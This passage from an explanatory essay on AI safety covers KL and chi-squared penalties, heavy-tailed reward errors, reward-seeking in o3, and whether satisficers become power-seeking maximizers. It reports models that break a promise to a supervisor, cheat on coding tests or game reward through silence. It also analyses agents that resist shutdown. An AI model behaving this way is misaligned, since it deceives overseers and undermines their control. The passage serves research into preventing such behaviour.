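which *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) also derives. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) interprets the formula as an update of beliefs, with the original model as the prior and the reward as evidence. The result is a spread of responses, whereas pure maximization would settle on the top scorer.

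But the spread can be very narrow. Suppose β is 1, every ordinary response scores 0, and the model gives a flawed response once in a million tries.

| Score of the flawed response | Its probability under the KL penalty | Its highest possible probability under best-of-10 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.2% | 0.001% |
| 14 | 55% | 0.001% |
| 20 | 99.8% | 0.001% |

If all scores lie within a range of *R*, no response becomes more than e^(*R*/β) times as likely. With a range of 10 and β = 1, that factor is about 22,000. The factor is unbounded if scores have no upper limit. Training often stops before it reaches the optimum, so a real model may be milder than the formula implies, but the penalty doesn't guarantee this extra mildness.

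### Rare errors with enormous scores

The KL penalty can fail even when the trained model stays extremely close to the original. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) treat the proxy reward as true quality plus an error. They prove that if the error makes the reward heavy-tailed, some policies get arbitrarily high reward with KL divergence close to zero. Heavy-tailed means that extreme values become rarer more slowly than any exponential curve. If true quality isn't heavy-tailed, these policies are no better than the original model.

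Suppose the original model produces an error of size *x* with probability 1/*x*³, and training raises this to 1/*x*^0.8.

| Size of the error | Original probability | New probability | Rise in average reward | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 in a billion | 1 in 250 | 4 | 0.06 |
| 1 million | 1 in 10¹⁸ | 1 in 63,000 | 16 | 0.0005 |
| 1 billion | 1 in 10²⁷ | 1 in 16 million | 63 | 0.000003 |

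Making a rare response more likely increases the KL divergence in proportion to the logarithm of the increase in probability, but the reward grows with the size of the error. The model can therefore get more reward with less KL divergence by using bigger exploits less often. With light-tailed errors, such as those that follow a bell curve, extreme scores are too rare for this to work. If these errors are also independent of quality, and quality has no upper bound, weakening the KL penalty raises quality without limit.

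Selecting by a threshold has a similar problem. Kwa and colleagues also consider a satisficer that picks at random among outputs above some score, which makes it a quantilizer. If errors in the score are independent of quality and have a sufficiently heavy tail, raising the threshold eventually produces outputs of only average quality, because the highest scores come mostly from large errors. The quantilizer's limit on hidden harm still holds in this case.

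A target for the *average* reward doesn't help either, because the way to reach it with the smallest KL divergence may be a very rare exploit with a huge score. Moskovitz and colleagues' method, which minimizes KL while holding average rewards at their proxy points, would have this weakness if errors were heavy-tailed. Capping the reward for each response avoids it. But a cap can cause problems when real results are heavy-tailed, as in stock trading, because the system then has no incentive to prefer a large loss to a ruinous one.

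Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in two open reward models. They scored 30,000 random token strings with each model, and used the larger model to score another 16,000 strings written by a chat model. The scores looked mostly light-tailed. They then searched for high-scoring strings. Producing the best one 1% of the time would require about 13 nats of KL divergence and raise the average reward by only about 0.02. They couldn't search every possible string, but they found no sign of the catastrophic case in these models.

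A reward model with light-tailed errors can still be unsafe, because its errors may depend on the quality of the response. Suppose a reward model scores very good and very bad responses exactly right but scores middling ones erratically. As the threshold rises, nearly all the responses that pass will be middling ones the model overrated. Kwa and colleagues think some kind of dependence between error and quality explains why too much optimization lowered true quality in earlier experiments by Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton.

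### Staying close to an imitator

A KL penalty keeps a system close to a model that *predicts* human behaviour, not to human behaviour itself. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) shows how much the two can differ. Suppose people never take some action, but a predictor trained on them gives it a probability of 1%. An agent that takes it 1% of the time matches the predictor exactly, so it incurs no penalty for doing something people would never do.

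A careful predictor has to assign some probability to such actions in new situations, because people might behave normally until some unprecedented event and then do something quite different. If describing that switch takes only 20 more bits than describing normal behaviour, an ideal predictor gives it a weight of at least 2⁻²⁰, or about one in a million. An agent can then adopt the new behaviour for the rest of its life with a total KL divergence from the predictor of about 14 nats. Maximizing a reward can be simple to describe, so it may be one of the behaviours that require less divergence.

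More training data barely helps. Cohen and colleagues prove that their bound doesn't depend directly on the amount of data. More data only makes simple events less likely to be unprecedented, and does so extremely slowly. The proof concerns an ideal predictor that no computer could run, so it is a warning about the direction of progress and doesn't measure the risk in current models.

Another experiment tested a real model, Mixtral. In a simulated conversation, an agent played a teacher and earned reward when the student's replies sounded positive. An empty reply counted as neutral and earned 0.5. With a KL limit of 20 nats over a 256-token transcript, the agent learned to say nothing, and the student mostly said nothing back. Most of the KL divergence came from the initial switch to silence, and staying silent afterwards added little. With a limit of 10 nats, the agent did this less reliably.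 GPT-3.5 judged the original model's teaching better than the 20-nat agent's in 89% of comparisons, and better than the 10-nat agent's in 85%.

Ten nats is a large allowance. Best-of-10 uses only 1.4, and best-of-n would need about 60,000 draws to use ten. But developers often set the penalty per token, and a small amount per token adds up over a long conversation. In the experiment, giving the agent a longer conversation with the same total allowance didn't make silence less frequent. Cohen and colleagues therefore recommend limiting the total.

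Their proposed remedy is a pessimistic imitator, which keeps a set of plausible models of the demonstrator and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns. If even one plausible model gives an action zero probability, the imitator never takes it. The probabilities then add up to less than 1, and the agent asks a person for help with the remaining probability. In theory, these requests become rare over time. Nobody yet knows how to build a practical version for a language model. The same idea would help a quantilizer whose base distribution comes from a predictor.

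### Chi-squared penalties

Another option is to replace KL with chi-squared divergence. If we maximize E[*r*] − (β/2) × chi-squared, the solution is

π(*y*) = π₀(*y*) × max(0, 1 + (*r*(*y*) − *m*)/β),

where *m* makes the probabilities add up to 1. Probability now rises in a straight line with reward, where under KL it rises exponentially. In the earlier example with β = 1, the one-in-a-million response that scores 20 gets a probability of about 21 in a million, compared with 99.8% under the KL penalty. There is still no fixed limit, but a response needs a score of about a million to become a million times as likely.

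*Correlated Proxies* (2024) shows that a chi-squared penalty can guarantee an improvement in the true reward. Measure the proxy and the true reward in standard deviations under the reference policy, and call their correlation ρ. The proxy is then ρ times the true reward plus √(1 − ρ²) times an error that is uncorrelated with it. A policy at a chi-squared divergence of *D* can raise the average error by at most √*D*, so

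true gain ≥ (proxy gain − √((1 − ρ²)*D*)) / ρ.

With a correlation of 0.8 and a divergence of 1, a proxy gain of 0.9 guarantees a true gain of about 0.38. A proxy gain of 0.5 guarantees nothing, because errors could account for all of it. The guarantee holds even if the errors are heavy-tailed, as long as their variance is finite. In the table of increasingly large exploits above, KL divergence shrinks towards zero, but chi-squared divergence rises from about 16,000 in the first row to 4 trillion in the last.

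The developer still has to know how well the proxy correlates with the true reward, which means measuring the true reward on a sample of ordinary behaviour. That sample might not include a very rare disaster.

The penalty in *Correlated Proxies* compares how often two policies reach each situation and act in it, because small differences in single actions can lead to very different situations. This penalty achieved a higher true reward in all of the test environments than penalizing differences in actions alone. Chi-squared often did better than KL and was less sensitive to the weight of the penalty. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) builds on this framework, which defines reward hacking as doing worse on the true reward than the reference policy. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* applies chi-squared regularization to choosing among sampled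 responses.

### If training favours pleasing the grader

These methods limit how far a system moves from its starting model, so they are only as safe as that model. Developers may apply them to a model that has already had extensive reinforcement learning, which may have taught it to pursue high scores for their own sake.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, tested this on versions of OpenAI's o3 from one training run without safety training. They define reward-seeking as the degree to which a model's behaviour depends on what it believes its grader rewards. They changed those beliefs by training copies of each version on invented documents. In one set of documents, the grader rewards finishing the task at all costs, while company leaders want honesty. In the other set, the two preferences are swapped.

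The model then had to promise a supervisor that it wouldn't use an editing tool it needed to finish a coding task. The table gives the share of runs in which it broke the promise.

| Version of o3 | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late version mostly did what it believed the grader wanted, even when it believed the company's leaders wanted the opposite. Højmark and colleagues found the same trend in harmless coding style choices, such as single or double quotation marks. Across 14 sets of tasks, the grader's influence grew during training, while conflicts between other authorities, such as users and company leaders, changed the model's behaviour comparatively little.

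They also tested a version of the open model gpt-oss-120b that had learned to cheat on coding tests. On one style choice, reversing the grader's preference shifted the original model's behaviour by 33 percentage points on average and the cheating model's by 86. For Kimi K2.5, another model, the shift rose only from 2 points to 15.

The o3 results come from a single training run, and most of the tasks were short. In December 2026, the LessWrong user vigji tried to replicate the effect on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, but the effect didn't appear (*Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*). Reinforcement learning therefore doesn't always produce measurable reward-seeking, and nobody has established which differences between o3 and Olmo 3 explain the different results.

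The variety of training tasks may affect whether a model learns to seek reward. Unlike a trick for one kind of problem, trying to please the grader works on almost any task. *Physics of RL* explores this in a toy mathematical model, where more diverse training can make reward-seeking dominate even if it is very rare at first.

A trait can also spread without earning any reward itself. Let *w* be an output's new probability divided by its old one. Then for any kind of selection,

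new frequency of a trait = old frequency + covariance of the trait with *w*.

A trait becomes more common if outputs that show it also tend to have some other quality that scores well. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) demonstrates this in a small simulated policy whose reward never depended on the trait. A trait can't spread this way if no output shows it.

A single round of best-of-10 can make a trait at most ten times as common, but training has many rounds. If a trait starts in 2% of outputs and each round raises its odds by a tenth, it is in about 70% of them after 50 rounds. Limiting the final selection can't undo that. Højmark and colleagues' results also suggest that safety tests could mislead a developer about the starting model. Changing what the late version of o3 believed about its grader made it almost ten times as likely to break its promise, which is close to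 the largest increase best-of-10 could cause. A developer who measured the 9% rate while the model expected rewards for honesty would be applying the tenfold limit to a rate that doesn't hold when the model's beliefs about its grader change.

Developers could use the model from before reinforcement learning as the base distribution, but they would lose much of what the training added. If that model solves a hard problem once in 10,000 tries, a 0.1-quantilizer solves it at most once in 1,000.

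The alternative is to change what training teaches. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (Cloud, 2026) uses an imperfect monitor to flag outputs that look like reward hacking. Training on the flagged outputs changes only a set of extra parameters, which the developer later removes. The monitor doesn't affect the reward, so the model doesn't learn to hide from it. In tests on models with up to 8 billion parameters, removing the extra parameters reduced or eliminated the unwanted behaviour and kept the improvement on the intended tasks. OpenAI reports that rewarding beneficial traits in realistic scenarios improved dozens of measures of aligned behaviour, including in areas outside the training. But if a model learns to act well because it expects a grader to reward it, it will look just as good on any test where it expects the same grader. Apollo Research's *Toward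 a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) describes how to measure which training pressures make a trait more common, which could help developers find the cause before the trait spreads.

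## Does a satisficing agent stay a satisficer?

A developer can limit how hard a system optimizes, but a capable system might rewrite its own code or build other systems that lack the limit. The AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong argued in *Satisficers want to become maximisers* (2011) that a satisficer has no reason to avoid this and often has some reason to do it.

### Armstrong's argument

Armstrong's satisficer values every paperclip equally, and its goal is met once its expected number of paperclips reaches nine, so a 90% chance of ten is enough. After that, its goal gives it no reason to make more paperclips or to keep counting the ones it has.

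The argument starts from a comparison. A maximizer always takes the decision with the highest expected utility, and a satisficer sometimes takes another one. So if U is the number of paperclips,

E(U, given an agent that maximizes U) ≥ E(U, given an agent that satisfices U).

If a satisficer has a plan that reaches its target, it can also reach the target by rewriting itself as a maximizer and leaving the planning to the maximizer. This is the easier route when the plan is complicated and the rewrite is simple. Armstrong allows one exception, where other agents punish maximizers for being maximizers. Otherwise, Armstrong thinks we should assume that satisficers are as likely to be dangerous as maximizers, unless designers ban every version of this rewrite.

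This shows that the rewrite is acceptable to the satisficer, which is weaker than the "want" in the title. If the agent can also reach nine paperclips without rewriting itself, its goal doesn't favour either option. Ease matters only if the agent cares about effort, which isn't part of a target of nine paperclips. The target also rules out very little else. For example, the agent could turn itself into a maximizer of something unrelated to paperclips, provided the new machine makes nine of them first.

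A reader with the username BruceyB described a case where the satisficer does have a reason to change. A satisficer with a target of 9 expected paperclips is on a game show that begins with a coin toss. If it loses, it gets 8 paperclips. If it wins, the host offers it 9, which it can refuse in order to get 10. A satisficer would accept the 9, so before the toss it expects ½ × 8 + ½ × 9 = 8.5. A maximizer would refuse the 9 and take the 10, so it expects ½ × 8 + ½ × 10 = 9. The satisficer can therefore reach its target only by becoming a maximizer before the toss.

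Other readers replied that the contestant could choose a complete strategy in advance, such as "refuse the 9", without rewriting itself. With a target of 9, that strategy is the same as the maximizer's. But with a target of 8.7, the contestant could refuse the 9 just 40% of the time and still meet its target, because ½ × 8 + ½ × 9.4 = 8.7. The aspiration-based planner described earlier would do this by carrying its target forward and aiming for 9.4 after a win. So the contestant has to act like a maximizer only when its target is the highest it can achieve.

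### Three agents with the same name

Armstrong's readers disagreed partly because they were picturing different agents:

- A **content agent** accepts any plan whose expected number of paperclips is at least nine. This is Armstrong's satisficer.
- A **capped maximizer** maximizes the expected number of paperclips but counts no more than nine of them, so its goal is E[min(paperclips, 9)].
- A **chance maximizer** maximizes the probability of having at least nine.

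Four plans show how much they differ.

| Plan | Expected paperclips | Expected paperclips, counting at most 9 | Chance of at least 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 for certain | 9 | 9 | 100% |
| 90% chance of 10, otherwise none | 9 | 8.1 | 90% |
| 8 for certain | 8 | 8 | 0% |
| One-in-a-million chance of 20 million, otherwise none | 20 | 0.000009 | 0.0001% |

The content agent rejects only the certain 8. It is indifferent between the wild gamble and a certain nine paperclips, which doesn't fit what people mean by "good enough". The capped maximizer rates the certain 8 almost as highly as the second plan and the gamble as nearly worthless. The chance maximizer ranks the certain 8 last.

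Only the content agent departs from expected-utility maximization. It is indifferent between 9 paperclips and 18, yet it accepts a coin toss for 18 and rejects a coin toss for 9, which violates the independence condition in von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem. One reader objected that Armstrong had given the satisficer a maximizer's utility function and treated the threshold as an outside restriction, and that the agent would have no reason to change if the threshold were part of its utility function. Armstrong answered that such an agent is already a maximizer. In the end they agreed about how each agent would behave and disagreed only about which one should be called a satisficer.

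### Never quite certain

An agent whose goal is capped at nine paperclips may still be unsafe. It gains nothing from a tenth paperclip, but it can always become a little more certain that it has made nine. Suppose a chance maximizer has made nine paperclips and thinks there is a 1% chance that it miscounted. Each recount, with a better instrument than the last, removes nine-tenths of the remaining doubt.

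| Recounts | Chance of at least nine | Gain from the latest recount (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99% | – |
| 1 | 99.9% | 0.9 |
| 2 | 99.99% | 0.09 |
| 3 | 99.999% | 0.009 |

The gains shrink quickly but never reach zero. Since the agent wants nothing else, it prefers any gain to stopping, even if the next instrument uses a whole country's electricity. *Superintelligence 12*, a reading guide to Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, gives the same example with ten paperclips and calls it "infrastructure profusion", in which an AI system turns most resources into infrastructure in a way that harms people. The capped maximizer has the same problem. If a miscount would mean there are only eight paperclips, each new instrument raises its expected score, from 8.99 to 8.999 and so on. The content agent could make one more paperclip, which would raise its expected number to 9.99, and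 then stop.

The obvious remedy is to penalize effort. If each recount carries a penalty equivalent to 0.05 percentage points, the agent recounts twice and stops, because a third recount would gain only 0.009 points. This works as long as the penalty covers everything the agent might use up. If it covers only the agent's own computing time, the agent can have another machine do the counting. The agent is also now minimizing a penalty, which has the usual dangers of a proxy. For example, it may take nine paperclips from somebody's desk because making them would incur a larger penalty.

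A time requirement is no easier to add. One of Armstrong's readers pointed out, in effect, that an agent that must finish as soon as possible is a maximizer of speed. Such an agent has a reason to take shortcuts. A fixed deadline is better, because if the goal is to have nine paperclips on the desk at noon, nothing the agent does after noon can change whether it succeeded, and it has no reason to keep checking. Before noon, it still has a reason to make success as certain as it can, unless its user caps the probability of success, as the aspiration-based planner allows.

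### A ceiling as well as a floor

Another reader suggested an agent that is satisfied only if its expected number of paperclips is between 8 and 11. In 2017 Armstrong concluded that such agents, called doubly bounded satisficers, don't all become maximizers, because if a paperclip maximizer would make a trillion paperclips, an agent that turned itself into one would overshoot its range.

The range may not prevent harm, depending on the agent's surroundings. If there is only enough wire for ten paperclips, a maximizer would also end up within the range, so the agent could still become one. The range also applies to the average outcome, so it allows an agent to do nothing except take a one-in-100-billion chance of releasing the trillion-paperclip maximizer, which gives an expected total of 10. Nor does a limit on paperclips restrict what else the agent might do while making them.

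Giving the agent several targets helps in a similar way. An agent that also had to leave enough wire for other people couldn't become a simple paperclip maximizer, which would use all of it. Armstrong replied that it could combine the targets into one quantity,

min(U₁ − N₁, U₂ − N₂),

where N₁ and N₂ are the targets for the two measures, and become a maximizer of that. Such a machine would at least protect both measures. The reader who raised the point thought that with hundreds of targets, it would become hard to satisfy them all while badly neglecting something people care about that isn't on the list. That may be true of things that tend to rise and fall with the listed measures, but it gives no protection to anything that doesn't.

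### Building a maximizer instead

A satisficer that can't change its own code could still build a separate maximizer to reach its target. One of Armstrong's readers considered this the more realistic danger, because a machine that gathers resources without limit is often a simple way to reach a modest target, and it may keep running after the target is met.

MIRI presents quantilizers as a possible answer. Building a maximizer is an effective way to satisfice but not necessarily to quantilize. If handing decisions to a maximizer is "bizarre" under the base distribution, the quantilizer will rarely do it, even if doing so would score well.

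Whether a quantilizer would delegate to a maximizer depends on what counts as ordinary behaviour. Engineers routinely train programs to get the highest possible score on some measure, which is delegating to a maximizer of a sort. If 2% of the solutions in the base distribution took that form and were also the highest-scoring 2%, a 0.02-quantilizer would delegate every time. Designers would have to remove these solutions from the base distribution or make sure that the resulting programs were harmless.

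### Why many goals favour staying on

*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) gives a reason to worry about a satisficer even if it stays a satisficer. Power here roughly means the ability to reach many different outcomes, which usually requires an agent to keep running.

In their example, the video-game character Pac-Man can go left, where a ghost eats him, or right, where he can reach a cherry or an apple. The ghost represents an AI system being shut down. Suppose the three outcomes are worth 10, 5 and 0, in any of the six possible orders. A maximizer picks the outcome worth 10, and a satisficer with a threshold of 3 picks at random between the outcomes worth 10 and 5.

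| Agent | Orders in which it always survives | Orders in which it survives half the time | Orders in which it always dies | Average chance of survival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximizer | 4 | 0 | 2 | 2/3 |
| Satisficer | 2 | 4 | 0 | 2/3 |

The averages match because two of the three outcomes require Pac-Man to survive. An agent that ignored the values and picked an outcome at random would also survive two times out of three, so optimizing less hard doesn't change the average.

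The general result concerns decision rules that are *retargetable*, which means that swapping the values of outcomes can redirect the agent from one set of outcomes to another. Call the outcomes available without power A and those that need power B. If B contains *n* copies of A, then for any utility function,

rearrangements that favour B ≥ *n* × rearrangements that favour A.

A rearrangement favours B if it makes the agent more likely to end up in B than in A. In the Pac-Man example, *n* is 2. For the maximizer, 4 rearrangements favour B and 2 favour A. For the satisficer, 2 favour B and none favour A. In a game with a thousand ways to continue and one way to stop, *n* would be a thousand. Turner and Tadepalli prove the result for maximizing, minimizing, Boltzmann-rational choice, satisficing and picking the best of several random options. It also holds for any other rule that selects among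 outcomes using only their expected utilities.

### When the result applies

For each copy of A in B, there must be a way to swap outcomes in pairs that turns A into that copy and leaves the agent's full set of options unchanged. Real environments rarely have such exact symmetry, although a rough version of the tendency could survive without it.

The agent must also choose among final outcomes, not just its next moves. At the start of the game Montezuma's Revenge, a player can go up, down, left or right, or jump. Suppose every move except going down the ladder is fatal. If an agent assigns values to the moves themselves, most assignments will lead it to choose one of the other four moves and die. The agent also has to be capable enough to reach the outcomes. DQN, an early deep-learning algorithm, never gets out of the game's first room, so changing the rewards can't make it leave. Turner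 and Tadepalli speculate that better learning algorithms will be easier to retarget, partly because people want systems that can do many different tasks.

The result covers quantilizers only if their base distribution gives every option equal probability. A quantilizer based on human behaviour can break the symmetry. Suppose people accept shutdown 98% of the time and choose each of two alternatives 1% of the time. A 0.5-quantilizer with this base distribution accepts shutdown at least 96% of the time, whatever values we give the three outcomes.

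Satisficers can break the symmetry too, if they don't choose at random among acceptable outcomes. If the satisficer in the table chose shutdown whenever shutdown met its threshold, it would shut down in four of the six orders. A maximizer can shut down in at most two, because shutdown has to be the best outcome. The threshold lets the designer add a safer rule for choosing among acceptable outcomes, but the designer still has to specify that rule.

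### What counting goals can't show

Turner and Tadepalli say they haven't proved that people will build AI systems that seek power over the world. Their theorem counts possible goals. To predict whether people will build such systems, we would also need to know how likely training is to produce each goal.

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, makes this point against an earlier theorem that Turner proved with other colleagues. Someone who would rather help an old lady across the road than rob her could have had the opposite preference, but that tells us little about what they will do or how close they came to being a robber. Adding blackmail and murder to their options increases the number of ways to rearrange their values so that they favour crime, but it doesn't make crime more likely. Similarly, in machine learning, the functions that fit a network's training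 data but fail on new data vastly outnumber those that work on both, yet trained networks often generalize well.

Thorstad also shows how much the theorem's result depends on what counts as a separate outcome. Designers could replace the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that an agent can never leave. In the Pac-Man example, eight kinds of dream would bring the total to ten outcomes, and the average agent would choose a dream 80% of the time. Designers would then have an easy way to make agents harmless, if the theorem is a good guide to behaviour. But a sensible agent might see all the dreams as equivalent, in which case the number of outcomes would not reliably predict what it will do.

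Having many options isn't the same as having power over people. An agent that wants to save whales also benefits from keeping its options open. Thorstad argues that the catastrophic scenario requires much more, because agents would have to want power so much that they would permanently disempower humanity to get it. Most people would like more money, but few would rob a bank for it even if they could get away with it.

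Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, defends part of the original claim. Power is useful for most goals, but without knowing an agent's goals we often can't tell which of its options gives it more power. The claim therefore predicts little in ordinary situations, but it predicts more when an agent has a good chance of getting nearly absolute power. Tarsney assumes that agents maximize expected utility, so the argument covers capped maximizers and chance maximizers but not Armstrong's content agent.

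### Modest goals can still conflict with ours

A more direct objection, which needs no theorem, is that a satisficer's goal can still conflict with ours. An agent that wants only a few trillion paperclips still needs a great deal of metal. People would probably try to shut it down, so it has a reason to stop them. On this view, the danger comes from that conflict, and limiting how hard the agent optimizes doesn't remove it.

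The strength of the objection depends on the task and on how reliably the agent has to succeed. Suppose people interrupt a small task 1% of the time and nothing else can go wrong. An agent that needs a 95% chance of success can leave people in control, because it already has a 99% chance. An agent that maximizes its chance of success would still have a reason to remove the remaining 1%. If people interrupted the task 10% of the time, even the agent with the 95% target would have to prevent some of the interruptions, unless its designers lowered the target. One of Armstrong's readers noted that trying to take over would arouse opposition and might fail. That is a good reason for a weak agent not to try, but it would do little to deter an agent that expects to win.

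Designers of aspiration-based agents accept that conflicting goals are a serious problem. They propose that an agent, which gets its goals from tasks people give it, should refuse any task that would clearly interfere with what other people want, such as making trillions of paperclips. For the most powerful systems, a group of people could review each plan before the agent carries it out. The designers also don't want the agent to pick at random among acceptable plans, because dangerous plans may not be rare. The safety criteria in *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* could also include how much power a plan would give the agent.

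The designers offer this as one possible part of a safe system, not a complete solution. To refuse the right tasks, an agent has to recognize what other people would object to, which is a large part of the alignment problem. This is probably easier when the task is to make ten paperclips than when it is to make ten trillion. Measuring power is also difficult. Counting every state an agent could reach is impractical in a large environment, so the designers are looking for approximations that it can calculate one step at a time.
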